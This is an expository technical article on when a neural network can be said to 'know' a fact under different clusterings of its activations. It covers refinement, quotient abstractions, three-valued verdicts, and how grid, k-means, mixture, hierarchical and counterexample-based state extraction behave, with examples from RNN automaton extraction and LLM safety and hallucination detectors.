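If the auditor gained information while the network's partition stayed the same, it would keep everything it knew about what the network knows. "The network knows p" would be true at the same points as before, so the auditor could treat it like a ground fact. For example, if the auditor could also read the network's C-labels, it would know at point 3 that the network knows p, and it would keep everything it knew from the outputs. An agent that gains information can lose knowledge of a statement about what another agent knows only when that other agent's partition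 changes.

The auditor's conclusion can flip even when it is common knowledge. The auditor's partition is a coarsening of both C and F, so whatever the auditor knows is common knowledge between the auditor and the network. At point 4, it is common knowledge under C that the network does not know whether p, and common knowledge under F that it does.

### When merging states creates new behaviour

So far the analyst has relabelled a system's states without changing its runs. Researchers also use clusters to build a small machine, an *extracted automaton*, which they study in place of the original system. *ReGA* (2025), for example, clusters a language model's internal representations into abstract states and counts how often safe inputs lead from one to another. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests abstractions of trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, against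 processes whose dynamics are known, to find where the abstractions fail.

An extracted automaton can have runs that the original lacks. Suppose a machine moves from state u to v and stays there, but if started in w, it moves to z and stays there. If an analyst merges v and w, the new machine can go from u to the merged state and then to z, although no run of the original goes from u to z.

The extra behaviour can remove knowledge even where the analyst has not merged the current state. Suppose a separate record shows where the machine started. In the original system, a machine in state z must have started in w, so it knows that it started there. In the merged version, it could also have started in u, so it does not know this. Although z itself is unmerged, its cell now includes a point that the real system never reaches.

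### The quotient construction

Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, showed which conclusions are still safe. They work with *global states*, each of which combines the local states of all agents. Every agent has a protocol, which lists the actions it may take in each local state, and an update rule, which says how its local state changes when all agents have acted. The abstract system, or *quotient*, comes from merging each agent's states separately:

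1. For each agent, the analyst sorts the local states into classes, and does the same with the actions.
2. An abstract agent may take a class of actions in a class of states if some action in the one is allowed in some state in the other. Abstract updates likewise follow from any update between members.
3. The abstract initial states are the classes of the original initial states.
4. An atom, meaning a basic statement about global states, remains only if merging never joins a global state where it is true to one where it is false.

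Step 4 can remove the fact under study. Suppose the network is the only agent and has a separate local state at each of the ten points. Merging these states into the cells of C puts point 4, where the customer has paid, in the same cell as point 9, where the customer has not. The abstract system then lacks the atom p, so statements about payment have no truth value in it. To keep p, the analyst can treat the customer as another agent, whose state is "paid" or "unpaid", and leave that agent's states unmerged. Then the cell {4,5,9} with "paid" and the same cell with "unpaid" are distinct global states, and p has a truth value at each.

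The theorem covers *universal* formulas about time and knowledge. These are like positive formulas but can also include statements about all possible futures, such as "whatever happens next, φ will eventually be true". They cannot include statements that some particular future is possible. If a universal formula uses only the remaining atoms and is true of the abstract system, it is also true of the original.

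The proof first shows that the abstract system *simulates* the original. Write [g] for the abstract state that contains the global state g. Then:

- If g is an initial state, so is [g].
- g and [g] agree on all the remaining atoms.
- If the system can move from g to h, the abstract system can move from [g] to [h], because the actions and updates behind the original move have classes that allow the abstract one.
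- If an agent has the same local state at g and h, its abstract local states at [g] and [h] are the same too. When g and h are reachable, so are [g] and [h], by the first and third points.

It follows by induction that every universal formula true at [g] is also true at g. For the knowledge step, suppose an agent knows φ at [g], and let h be any reachable state where the agent has the same local state as at g. Then [h] is in the agent's cell at [g], so φ is true at [h] and, by the induction hypothesis, at h. Since h was arbitrary, the agent knows φ at g. The steps for the temporal operators work the same way, because every future in the original system has a counterpart in the abstract one.

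### A failure on the abstract system settles nothing

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a card game. Two players, A and B, each get nine cards from a deck of ten red and ten black. Any red card beats any black one, and otherwise the higher number wins. The players remember all the moves. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁸ reachable states, too many to check. The abstract version ignores the numbers on the cards and the players' memories, which leaves about five million states.

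In the abstract game, if B has only red cards, she knows that she will win and knows that A knows it. This formula is universal, so its truth there guarantees its truth in the real game. The formula "if B has only red cards, she will eventually know that she has won" is also universal. It is true of the real game, where B remembers every round, but false of the abstract one. At the end of the abstract game, B has an empty hand and no memory, so she is in the same state whether she won or lost.

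Their other example is a version of the sender and receiver in which the message can be any value from a set of any size. They want to verify that a sender with an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the value. For any chosen value d, they merge all the other values into one, which turns the system into the simple version with a single bit. Checking that small system is therefore enough to verify the statement for every set of values, even an infinite one. If they merged d with the other values too, they would lose the atom "the value is d", and the theorem would no longer apply to the statement.

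If an extracted automaton seems not to know something, the original system may really be ignorant of it, but the merge may instead have joined states that the original keeps apart or created situations that never occur. If the automaton does know something, so does the original system, provided that the automaton includes every transition of the original. An automaton built from a sample of transitions may lack some of them, and then the third point of the simulation fails.

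In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) ask how the truth of temporal statements can change as an analyst splits merged states step by step. They call a statement a *button* if, once true, it stays true in all further refinements, and a *switch* if further refinement can always make it true and can always make it false. Universal formulas are buttons. A statement that some future is possible can become false, because splitting a state can remove the path that made it true.

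Some systems with infinitely many states have switches, which are statements that further refinement can always make true or false. No finite abstraction gives a final answer about these statements. If a system has only finitely many points, splitting has to stop once each point is alone in its local state, and every statement then has a final truth value.

### Three-valued verdicts

An ordinary check on a coarse partition returns "does not know p" both when a finer partition would agree and when it would not. Three-valued semantics avoids this by allowing the verdict "undetermined". Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, in *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, use these rules:

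- "The agent knows φ" is true if φ is true at every point of the agent's cell.
- It is false if φ is false at the current point.
- In all other cases it is undetermined.

Under these rules, any statement that evaluates to true or false in the abstract system has the same truth value in the original. The table applies the rules to the ten points, again treating the customer's payment as a separate state so that p always has a definite value.

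| Points | "Knows p" under C, two-valued | "Knows p" under C, three-valued | "Knows p" under F, two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | true | true | true |
| 4, 5 | false | undetermined | true |
| 6 | false | undetermined | false |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | false | false | false |

The verdict is undetermined exactly where p is true and the cell is mixed, which is where a refinement could give the network knowledge of p. The rules also correctly identify when a claim about the auditor's knowledge could change. When the output is "I don't know", the statement "the auditor knows that the network does not know p" is undetermined under C at 4, 5 and 9. When the output is "not p", the statement "the auditor knows that the network knows whether p" is true.

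These rules can never confirm that the network is ignorant of whether a ground fact p holds. Ignorance requires "knows p" and "knows not p" to both be false, but the rules would establish this only if p and not p were both false at the current point, which is impossible. The rules also leave some statements undetermined even though they are true under every partition. For example, if "the network knows p" is undetermined, so is "the network knows p or does not know p".

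Belardinelli and Lomuscio's method in *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties* can confirm that an agent does not know something, but it needs a stronger assumption. Each abstract local state is a set of original local states, and these sets may overlap. One relation covers the situations an agent *may* confuse with the present one, and a narrower relation covers those it *must* confuse with it. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation it may confuse with the present one, and does not know φ if φ is false in some situation it must confuse with the present one. Otherwise, whether the agent knows φ is undetermined.

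They use this to verify a claim about two counters that can take any integer value. They group one counter's values into six ranges, two of which overlap, and the other's into five. The check shows that whenever the first counter is at most 3, the agent that sees it knows that the second is also at most 3.

True and false verdicts in the abstract system both carry over to the original system, for all formulas about individual, common and distributed knowledge, if any two original global states belonging to the same abstract state are reachable from each other. C does not meet this condition as an abstraction of F, because the abstract state that combines {4,5,9} with "unpaid" includes F's state {4,5} with "unpaid", which never occurs. If it did occur, the network would be ignorant at 4 and 5 under F. To confirm ignorance in this way, an analyst would need to show that each finer state inside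 a mixed cell can occur both when p is true and when p is false, and the coarse clustering alone is not enough to show that.

### Refining until the verdict is clear

An undetermined verdict also shows where to split. Belardinelli and colleagues look for a *failure pair*, which consists of a state and a formula that is undetermined there even though all the simpler statements it depends on have definite values. If the formula is "the agent knows φ", the agent's cell must contain another state where φ is false. The procedure then checks whether these two states correspond to different local states in the original system. If so, it finds a condition that only one of those local states satisfies, adds it to the description of the agent's states, and tries again.

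In the example, "the network knows p" is undetermined at point 4 under C because C gives point 4 the same local state as point 9, where p is false. F gives the two points different local states, so the procedure can separate them, and the verdict at point 4 becomes true. At point 6, the three-valued verdict stays undetermined because F keeps points 6 and 7 together. But once no splits are left, the analyst has reached F and can apply the ordinary definition, under which the network is ignorant at point 6.

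Belardinelli and colleagues apply the procedure to an auction in which each bidder has a spending limit, aiming to show that it is common knowledge among the bidders that the auction will end. Their first abstraction records only whether the latest bid is zero and whether it is below the bidder's limit, which leaves the statement's truth value undetermined. For a bidder with a limit of 10, one round of the procedure adds the condition "the latest bid is at most 2", but the truth value is still undetermined. Further rounds eventually distinguish every bid up to each bidder's limit, and the statement then evaluates to true.

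In general, the procedure may never finish, because the original system can have infinitely many states and each round adds only finitely many. With a finite set of recorded activations, it must finish, because only finitely many splits are possible.

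## How are a network's activations divided into states, and which divisions are nested?

In the ten-point example, F refines C by design. With a real network, an analyst usually gets a coarse division and a fine one by running the same algorithm twice with different settings, say with five clusters and then with six. The second division has more cells but may not refine the first, in which case the theorem about ground facts does not apply. Only some methods guarantee refinement.

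The analyst can check this on the recorded activations, as with C and F, by testing whether activations that share a label in the second division always share a label in the first. Two divisions with the same number of cells are therefore nested only if they are identical.

### From activations to a short list of numbers

The analyst first runs the network on a set of inputs and records the activations at each point. Each record can be very long. The language model Llama-7b, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 values each, or 131,072 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *LUNA*).

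Many studies therefore shorten the lists with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the recorded activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only the first K directions, called components, shortens each list to K numbers. The analyst then divides the shortened lists into cells.

### Equal-interval grids

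The simplest method is to cut the range of each component into m equal intervals. A cell is a choice of one interval for each component, so with K components there are m^K cells, many of which are usually empty.

Dividing a component's range into more equal intervals is guaranteed to refine the old grid if the new grid keeps all the old boundaries, which happens when the new number of intervals is a multiple of the old. If a component ranges from 0 to 12, three intervals have boundaries at 4 and 8. Six intervals keep both and add 2, 6 and 10. Four intervals have boundaries at 3, 6 and 9, so activations of 3.5 and 5 share a cell although the three-interval grid separated them. Song and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 intervals per component. The grids with 10 and 15 both refine the one with 5, but the grid with 15 does not in general refine the one with 10.

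Keeping one more component also gives a refinement, because PCA leaves the first K components unchanged and the new one can only split existing cells. Both guarantees assume that each component's range stays fixed. If the analyst adds data and recomputes the ranges, the boundaries move.

Song and colleagues also varied how many consecutive steps of the network's output a grid state covers, from one to three. If the state records the cell at each step, a longer window refines a shorter one, just as perfect recall refines observation alone.

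### k-means and Gaussian mixtures

The k-means algorithm looks for k clusters whose members lie close together:

1. It places k centres, often at random.
2. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Each round lowers the total squared distance between activations and their centres, or leaves it the same. The result can depend on the starting centres, so analysts often run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest total.

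Raising k from 2 to 3 can move all the centres, so it may not just split one of the two clusters. In the example, the four points with the output "p" show how nesting can fail. Suppose the network's activation is a single number: 0 at point 3, 5 at point 6, 8 at point 7 and 12 at point 8.

| Division into two clusters | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| {3,6} and {7,8} | 20.5 |
| {3} and {6,7,8} | 24.7 |
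| {3,6,7} and {8} | 32.7 |

The best division into two is {3,6} and {7,8}. The best division into three is {3}, {6,7} and {8}, with a total of 4.5. The divisions are not nested, because points 6 and 7 share a cluster in the division into three but not in the division into two.

The customer has paid at points 3 and 6 but not at 7 or 8. With two clusters, the network knows at all four points whether the customer has paid. With three clusters, which are the cells of F, it does not know at 6 or 7. Refining states cannot remove knowledge, so an analyst who assumed that more clusters meant finer states would wrongly conclude that the theorem had failed.

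The starting centres matter even here, because all three divisions in the table are stable, meaning k-means stops if it reaches them. A run that stops at the second gives the cells of C, which F does refine.

A *Gaussian mixture model* treats the activations as a sample from k overlapping, bell-shaped clouds. Fitting adjusts each cloud's position, spread and weight to make the recorded activations as probable as it can. The analyst then assigns each activation to the cloud most likely to have produced it. Unlike k-means, a mixture can combine wide clusters with narrow ones. Adding a cloud changes the fit of all the others, so the new states may not nest inside the old ones either.

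In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and recorded how often it hallucinated, or stated something false. Akarlar then clustered the layer 15 activations at the end of each prompt, using 20 principal components. The last column below gives the share of the variation in hallucination rates between prompts that the k-means clusters account for.

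| k | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.550 |
| 6 | 0.396 |

Refinement cannot lower this share, because when a cluster splits, each part gets its own average rate, which fits its members at least as well as the old average did. The share falls between k = 5 and k = 6, so the six clusters do not refine the five. The F-statistics that Akarlar reports for the same clusters imply somewhat different shares, but these also fall, from about 0.57 to about 0.49. For Gaussian mixtures, the reported share drops from 0.539 to 0.469, but the F-statistics imply almost no change, so the evidence against nesting is weaker there.

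An analyst who needs nested divisions from k-means can run it again separately inside each existing cluster. The analyst can also combine two clusterings by keeping both labels for every activation, which gives their common refinement.

### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every activation in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Ward's method makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster averages. The merges form a tree, and the analyst cuts it at some level to get a division. Because the method never undoes a merge, any cut with more clusters refines any cut with fewer.

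With the same four activations, Ward's method first merges points 6 and 7, which gives the cells of F, and then adds point 8, which gives the two cells of C. The total squared distance for C is 24.7, compared with 20.5 for the best division into two. Nested divisions can therefore fit less closely, because Ward's method cannot separate 6 and 7 once it has merged them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies Ward's method to logs of language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps. It clusters the logged steps by features such as the type of tool and any error code, rather than clustering the network's activations. To choose the number of clusters, it computes a *silhouette score* for each candidate number. The score compares how close items are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other one. The resulting clusterings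 are all cuts of one tree, so they are nested and the theorem applies to them.

Cuts are guaranteed to be nested only if they come from the same tree, and adding data and clustering again can produce a different tree. The tree also contains only the recorded activations, so the analyst needs a rule for placing new ones. Assigning each new activation to the same cluster as its nearest recorded neighbour keeps the cuts nested.

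### Splitting on counterexamples

The methods so far divide activations by position, without checking whether the network behaves the same way for all activations in a cell. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) instead start with a single cell and split it only when the network's behaviour shows that it is too coarse.

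A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. The networks in this study accept or reject strings. The aim is to extract a finite automaton that does the same, which is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed next state for each combination of state and symbol. The procedure compares two candidate automata:

1. A learning algorithm called L* asks the network about particular strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
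2. A second automaton comes from the current division of the network's states into cells.
3. The procedure explores both automata in parallel until two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* automaton. There must then be some continuation after which the L* automaton accepts one string and rejects the other.
4. It runs both strings, with this continuation added, through the network. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton, L* receives the mistake as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton. If the network agrees with it, the two strings should not share a cell, and the procedure splits that cell.

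The procedure splits a cell by fitting a *support-vector classifier*, which draws a curved boundary around one network state and separates it from the others in the cell by as wide a margin as possible. The other cells stay the same, so each split adds one state.

Weiss and colleagues state the condition for a valid split formally. If p is the old division and p′ the new one, then for any network states h₁ and h₂,

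p(h₁) ≠ p(h₂) implies p′(h₁) ≠ p′(h₂).

This restates the definition of refinement, since states that were separate stay separate. The classifier sometimes fails to separate the chosen state from all the others, but the new division still refines the old one, and later splits can complete the separation.

Unlike later splits, the first one cuts the space along several of the dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, to avoid stopping too early at a tiny, wrong automaton. The experiments used ten dimensions, which allows up to 1,024 cells. This split is also a refinement, because the space starts as a single cell and any division refines it.

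Weiss and colleagues' procedure resembles Belardinelli and colleagues' use of failure pairs, but it separates two states when the network responds differently to some continuation, rather than when a statement about knowledge depends on separating them. A witness pair for a fact p can therefore stay in one cell if the network responds to both points in the same way. Even if the resulting automaton describes the network's behaviour perfectly, the network might count as ignorant of p under this division but as knowing p under a finer one.

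| Method | Change in setting | Is the new division a refinement? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | multiply the number of intervals by a whole number | yes |
| Grid | change to a number that is not a multiple | not in general |
| Grid | add a principal component | yes |
| k-means | raise k by one | not in general |
| k-means | run again with the same k | only if the result is identical |
| Gaussian mixture | add a cloud | not in general |
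| Hierarchical clustering | cut the same tree into more clusters | yes |
| Counterexample splitting | make another split | yes |

Although a grid with more intervals does not in general refine one with fewer, a grid with four intervals happens to refine one with three on the four points above, because it gives every point its own cell.

### How many states did recurrent networks need?

Researchers began extracting automata from recurrent networks in the early 1990s. They judged the number of states by how well the automaton matched the network or the language the network had learned, but neither comparison measures knowledge in the strict sense.

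Early work often used grids to divide activations into states. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each unit's range into equal intervals in networks with 8 units. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units, so other researchers turned to methods such as k-means.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested k-means on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s, such as "no three 0s in a row". For each grammar, they trained ten networks from different random starting states and clustered each network's states with every k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 automata per grammar. The share of automata that classified every test string correctly averaged 75% across the grammars and ranged from 50% to 100%.

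Most failures came from small values of k. Below 8 clusters, accuracy was poor and varied widely for five of the seven grammars. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Some correct automata needed six or seven states, so a smaller k could not produce them. A small k can also merge states that have different successors on the same input, which makes the network's transitions seem unpredictable.

Raising k, the number of clusters, above what was needed did little harm. The extra clusters mostly captured outliers, and a standard algorithm then merged automaton states that behaved alike. The final automaton could therefore have far fewer than k states, making it coarser than the clustering it came from.

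Weiss and colleagues found that larger networks were harder for both older methods. They tried a grid with only two intervals per unit, which gives about 10¹⁵ cells for the 50 units of their smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states, while counterexample splitting had produced small, accurate automata for the same networks within 30 seconds. The grid automata were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be only because each visited network state had its own cell. Ascribing knowledge based on such a grid would be uninformative for the same reason.

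They also trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses and clustered the activations using k-means with up to 100 clusters. The resulting automata matched the language only roughly, up to three levels of nesting, and accepted some unbalanced strings. Counterexample splitting reached eight levels.

Neither method gave a good automaton for a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The k-means automaton rejected every string. Counterexample splitting ran out of time, and its last complete automaton, with 134 states, did little better than chance on the training strings. But counterexample splitting did find errors in the network, which accepted "25.net" as an email address despite having scored 100% on its training and test sets.

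In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cluster a network's states with k-means and learn an automaton with probabilistic transitions. They adjust the number of clusters until the automaton agrees with the network as often as the user requires. On real sentiment-analysis data, agreement averaged over 90%, compared with under 60% for an earlier method. K-means clusterings with different k need not be nested, so a user who asks for closer agreement may get an automaton that is not a refinement of the previous one.

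In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 languages and, for each language, tried to predict the state of the smallest correct automaton from the network's activations. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. They then merged the automaton's states one pair at a time, each time choosing the pair whose merger gave the best accuracy, until two states were left. This produced a nested series of divisions of the automaton's states, rather than the network's.

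Accuracy rose as the automaton's states were merged, but some rise was inevitable, because a predictor that can identify state 1 and state 2 separately can also tell when the automaton is in one of the two. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their mergers with random ones, which did worse. Merging the automaton's states makes the question coarser but leaves the network's cells unchanged. An agent that doesn't know the exact state may still know which merged state contains it, so the rise in accuracy is consistent with the rule that merging an agent's own cells never adds knowledge of ground facts.

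### Varying the number of states in language models

Studies of language models use the states mainly to build detectors of, for example, harmful prompts or false answers. They usually report a detector's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Song and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tried 180 settings on three models, using either grids with 3, 5 or 10 components or k-means and Gaussian mixtures with 200, 400 or 600 clusters. The tasks were to detect unusual inputs, inputs altered to mislead the model, and false or faulty answers. Performance varied widely among the settings that separated normal from abnormal cases with statistical significance. On the programming test HumanEval, for example, their AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.90.

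No single number of states was best in every test. For detecting unusual inputs to Llama2-7b, a mixture with 200 clouds did best, with an AUC of 0.85, while one with 400 reached 0.83. For altered inputs to Alpaca-7b, grids with at least 10 billion cells did best, although the dataset contained only 11,484 texts. For false answers by Alpaca-7b, a grid with 125 cells (5 intervals on each of three components) and one with 1,000 (10 intervals on each) both scored 0.71. If their other settings were the same, the second grid refines the first, and the extra distinctions made no visible difference to detection.

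*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that using more states improved the detection of false answers by Alpaca-13B to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The clustering methods performed similarly below 150 clusters, but Gaussian mixtures did clearly better than k-means above that number. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater expressive power of models with more states. The improvement fits the idea that coarse clusters discard useful distinctions, but it does not show that the larger clusterings refined the smaller ones.

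*ReGA* needs far fewer states because it first identifies the directions in a model's activations that best distinguish safe from harmful text. It then groups the activations with k-means. The table shows its AUC for detecting harmful prompts sent to the model Vicuna.

| Number of states | 2 components | 4 components | 8 components | 16 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
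| 16 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

In *ReGA*, with 16 components, doubling the number of states from 8 to 16 lowered the AUC from 0.956 to 0.870. Unlike the fall in Akarlar's data, this one does not prove that the clusterings are not nested, because *ReGA* tests its detector on new inputs, while Akarlar measured the fit on the same prompts that formed the clusters. Even a true refinement can do worse on new inputs, because smaller clusters leave fewer examples for estimating each cluster's safety.

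Some of the other differences are due to chance. Five runs of k-means on Vicuna with the default settings (32 states and 8 components) gave AUCs from 0.965 to 1.000. Most of the differences in the table between 16, 32 and 64 states are smaller than this range. Runs with different scores must also have produced different clusterings, and none of these refines another because each has 32 clusters. Rerunning k-means with the same settings can therefore produce divisions that are not nested.

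A detector can be highly accurate even when the model does not know, in the strict sense, whether an input is safe. In a worked case in *ReGA*, a harmful prompt starts in a cluster where 92% of the examples are safe and ends in one where 12% are, and the detector correctly classifies it as unsafe. But both clusters contain safe and harmful examples, so if those clusters are the model's local states, the model does not know in either one whether the input is safe.

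## Which verdicts hold across clusterings that are not nested?

Several runs of k-means usually give clusterings that do not refine one another. Neither the theorem about ground facts nor the number of clusters ranks such clusterings. Let Q be a third partition of the ten points, with the six cells {1,7}, {2,3}, {4,5}, {6,8}, {9} and {10}. C has five cells, but neither partition refines the other.

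| Point | p | Cell in C | Verdict under C | Cell in Q | Verdict under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | {1,2} | knows p | {1,7} | ignorant |
| 2 | true | {1,2} | knows p | {2,3} | knows p |
| 3 | true | {3} | knows p | {2,3} | knows p |
| 4, 5 | true | {4,5,9} | ignorant | {4,5} | knows p |
| 6 | true | {6,7,8} | ignorant | {6,8} | ignorant |
| 7 | false | {6,7,8} | ignorant | {1,7} | ignorant |
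| 8 | false | {6,7,8} | ignorant | {6,8} | ignorant |
| 9 | false | {4,5,9} | ignorant | {9} | knows not p |
| 10 | false | {10} | knows not p | {10} | knows not p |

At point 1, the network knows under C that the customer has paid. Under Q it does not, because Q puts point 1 in the same cell as point 7, where the customer has not paid. At points 4, 5 and 9, the network has knowledge under Q but not under C. An analyst who compared only the totals (six points with knowledge under Q, four under C) would miss the loss at point 1.

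Even a partition with nine cells, which puts 1 and 7 together and every other point in its own cell, would leave the network without knowledge at point 1. A partition with only two cells, {1,2,3,4,5,6} and {7,8,9,10}, would give it knowledge at every point.

The analyst can check whether knowledge persists at a point by comparing the two cells that contain it. Q's cell lies inside C's at points 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, so at those points the network knows every ground fact under Q that it knew under C. At point 3, C's cell lies inside Q's. At points 1, 2 and 7, neither cell lies inside the other. In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) also compare agents point by point, and call two agents "epistemically incomparable" at a point where each has ruled out some possibility that the other has not.

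If the verdicts on p differ between two clusterings of the same points, the network knows whether p is true under one and doesn't know under the other. It can't know p under one and not-p under the other, because the current point belongs to a cell in each clustering, and p would have to be both true and false at that point.

### Four strengths of verdict

Given a family of clusterings, an analyst can ask whether the network knows a ground fact p at a point x:

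- under the common coarsening of the family;
- under every member of the family;
- under at least one member;
- under the common refinement.

Passing one of these tests implies passing the next. Every clustering in the family refines the common coarsening, so by the theorem about ground facts, knowledge under the common coarsening carries over to every member. Knowledge under every member implies knowledge under at least one, since the family is not empty. The common refinement refines every member, so knowledge under any one of them carries over to it. Because these steps use only refinement and the fact that the family is not empty, the same argument covers any positive formula about the network's own knowledge.

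Two points share a cell of the common refinement of C and Q when they share a cell in both partitions, which gives the cells {1}, {2}, {3}, {4,5}, {6,8}, {7}, {9} and {10}. Two points share a cell of the common coarsening when a chain of shared cells connects them. Q joins 3 to 2, C joins 2 to 1, Q joins 1 to 7, and C joins 7 to 6 and 8. The cells of the common coarsening are therefore {1,2,3,6,7,8}, {4,5,9} and {10}.

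The table shows where the network knows whether the customer has paid.

| Points | Common coarsening | Every member | At least one member | Common refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 4, 5, 9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes |
| 6, 8 | no | no | no | no |

Point 10 is alone in its cell under both clusterings, so no chain leads from it to a point where the customer has paid. At point 2 the network has knowledge under both C and Q, but the chain from 2 to 1 to 7 puts point 2 in a mixed cell of the common coarsening. At point 4 the network has knowledge only under Q. At point 7 it lacks knowledge under either clustering alone, but the two labels together rule out every other point. At point 6 it lacks knowledge in every case, because both clusterings group point 6 with point 8.

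A verdict under the common coarsening also holds under any untried clustering that refines it. Agreement among the members does not guarantee this. For example, a new clustering could put 1, 2 and 7 in one cell and each remaining point in its own cell. This clustering would refine the common coarsening of C and Q, but under it the network would be ignorant at point 2.

For ignorance, the order reverses. If the network is ignorant under the common refinement, it is ignorant under every member, and if it is ignorant under any member, it is ignorant under the common coarsening. But it can be ignorant under every member and not under the common refinement, as happens at point 7. The only point that shares a cell with 7 and disagrees with it about p is 6 under C and 1 under Q, so the common refinement separates 7 from both. Ignorance at a point survives in the common refinement if and only if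 some other point disagrees with it about p and shares its cell in every clustering. Points 6 and 8 form such a pair, so the network remains ignorant at both.

### One observer for each clustering

These four tests correspond to standard notions of group knowledge. Imagine one observer for each clustering, who has the full list of points but sees only the label that the clustering gives to the current point. As before, the observers have common knowledge of p when the network knows p under the common coarsening, and distributed knowledge of p when it knows p under the common refinement. The other two tests fall between these in strength. The observers have *mutual knowledge* of p, meaning that each of them knows p, when the network knows p under each of the clusterings, and at least one observer has *individual knowledge* of p when the network knows p under at least one of them.

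Halpern and Moses arrange these notions in the same order, with further levels between mutual and common knowledge. They illustrate the difference with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If Alice and Bob are the only muddy children, each knows that somebody is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows it.

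In the ten-point example, the observers of C and Q both know p at point 2. But the observer of C sees the label {1,2} and cannot rule out point 1, where the observer of Q does not know p, so the observer of C does not know that the observer of Q knows p. At point 3, both know that both know p, which is the second level. They do not reach the third level there, because p is false at point 7, which is three steps away (3 to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 7). In general, a fact reaches level k when it is true at every point within k steps.

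An analyst who has stored only one of the two labels can use these levels to tell whether that label is enough to infer that the network knows p under both clusterings. Either label is enough at point 3, but only the Q-label is enough at point 2.

Halpern and Moses prove that common and distributed knowledge obey the same logical laws as the knowledge of a single agent with a partition. The two tests in between do not obey all of them. At point 2 both observers know p, but they do not both know that both know it. The "at least one member" test breaks a more basic law. *Somebody Knows* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2021) shows that one member of a group may know a fact, and another may know that it implies a second fact, while nobody in the group knows the second.

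At point 7, the observer of C knows that the network's output is "p", because the output is "p" at 6, 7 and 8. The observer of Q cannot tell 7 from 1, but the output at 1 is "not p", so this observer knows that if the output is "p", the customer has not paid. Together these facts imply that the customer has not paid, but neither observer knows it. So an analyst who collects verdicts from different clusterings cannot treat them as premises known to one agent.

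A weaker rule does hold. If a group of two observers has individual knowledge of three facts, one observer must know at least two of them. Ågotnes and Wáng generalise this to n observers and n + 1 facts.

Pooling information from different clusterings can reveal much more than any single clustering. In Baltag and Smets's example, a closed box contains a penny and a quarter. One agent learns which side of the penny is up, another learns the same about the quarter, and a third learns only whether the coins match. None of them knows the state of both coins, but any two could work it out together. For any two of these agents, the common refinement puts each of the four possible states in its own cell, while the common coarsening puts all four in a single cell.

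The definition of pooling is open to dispute, and *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve versions. The usual one intersects the agents' cells, regardless of how the agents might share their information. A stricter one counts only what follows from the statements that the agents know, and it can give less knowledge when two possibilities satisfy exactly the same statements. One agent may have ruled out the first possibility and another the second, without either being able to say which one it has ruled out. Intersection seems the right choice for an analyst with several clusterings, because the analyst can record all the labels for each activation and look up which points share them.

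### Optimistic and pessimistic approximations

Researchers in data analysis independently developed two of the four tests in rough-set theory. Zdzisław Pawlak introduced it in 1982 to describe a set when the available data cannot distinguish some of its members from non-members. The *lower approximation* of a set contains the objects whose whole cell lies inside the set, and the *upper approximation* contains those whose cell overlaps it. The lower approximation of the points where p is true is K_C(p), the set of points where the network knows p under C. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) dates this link between rough sets and modal logic to the 1980s and 1990s.

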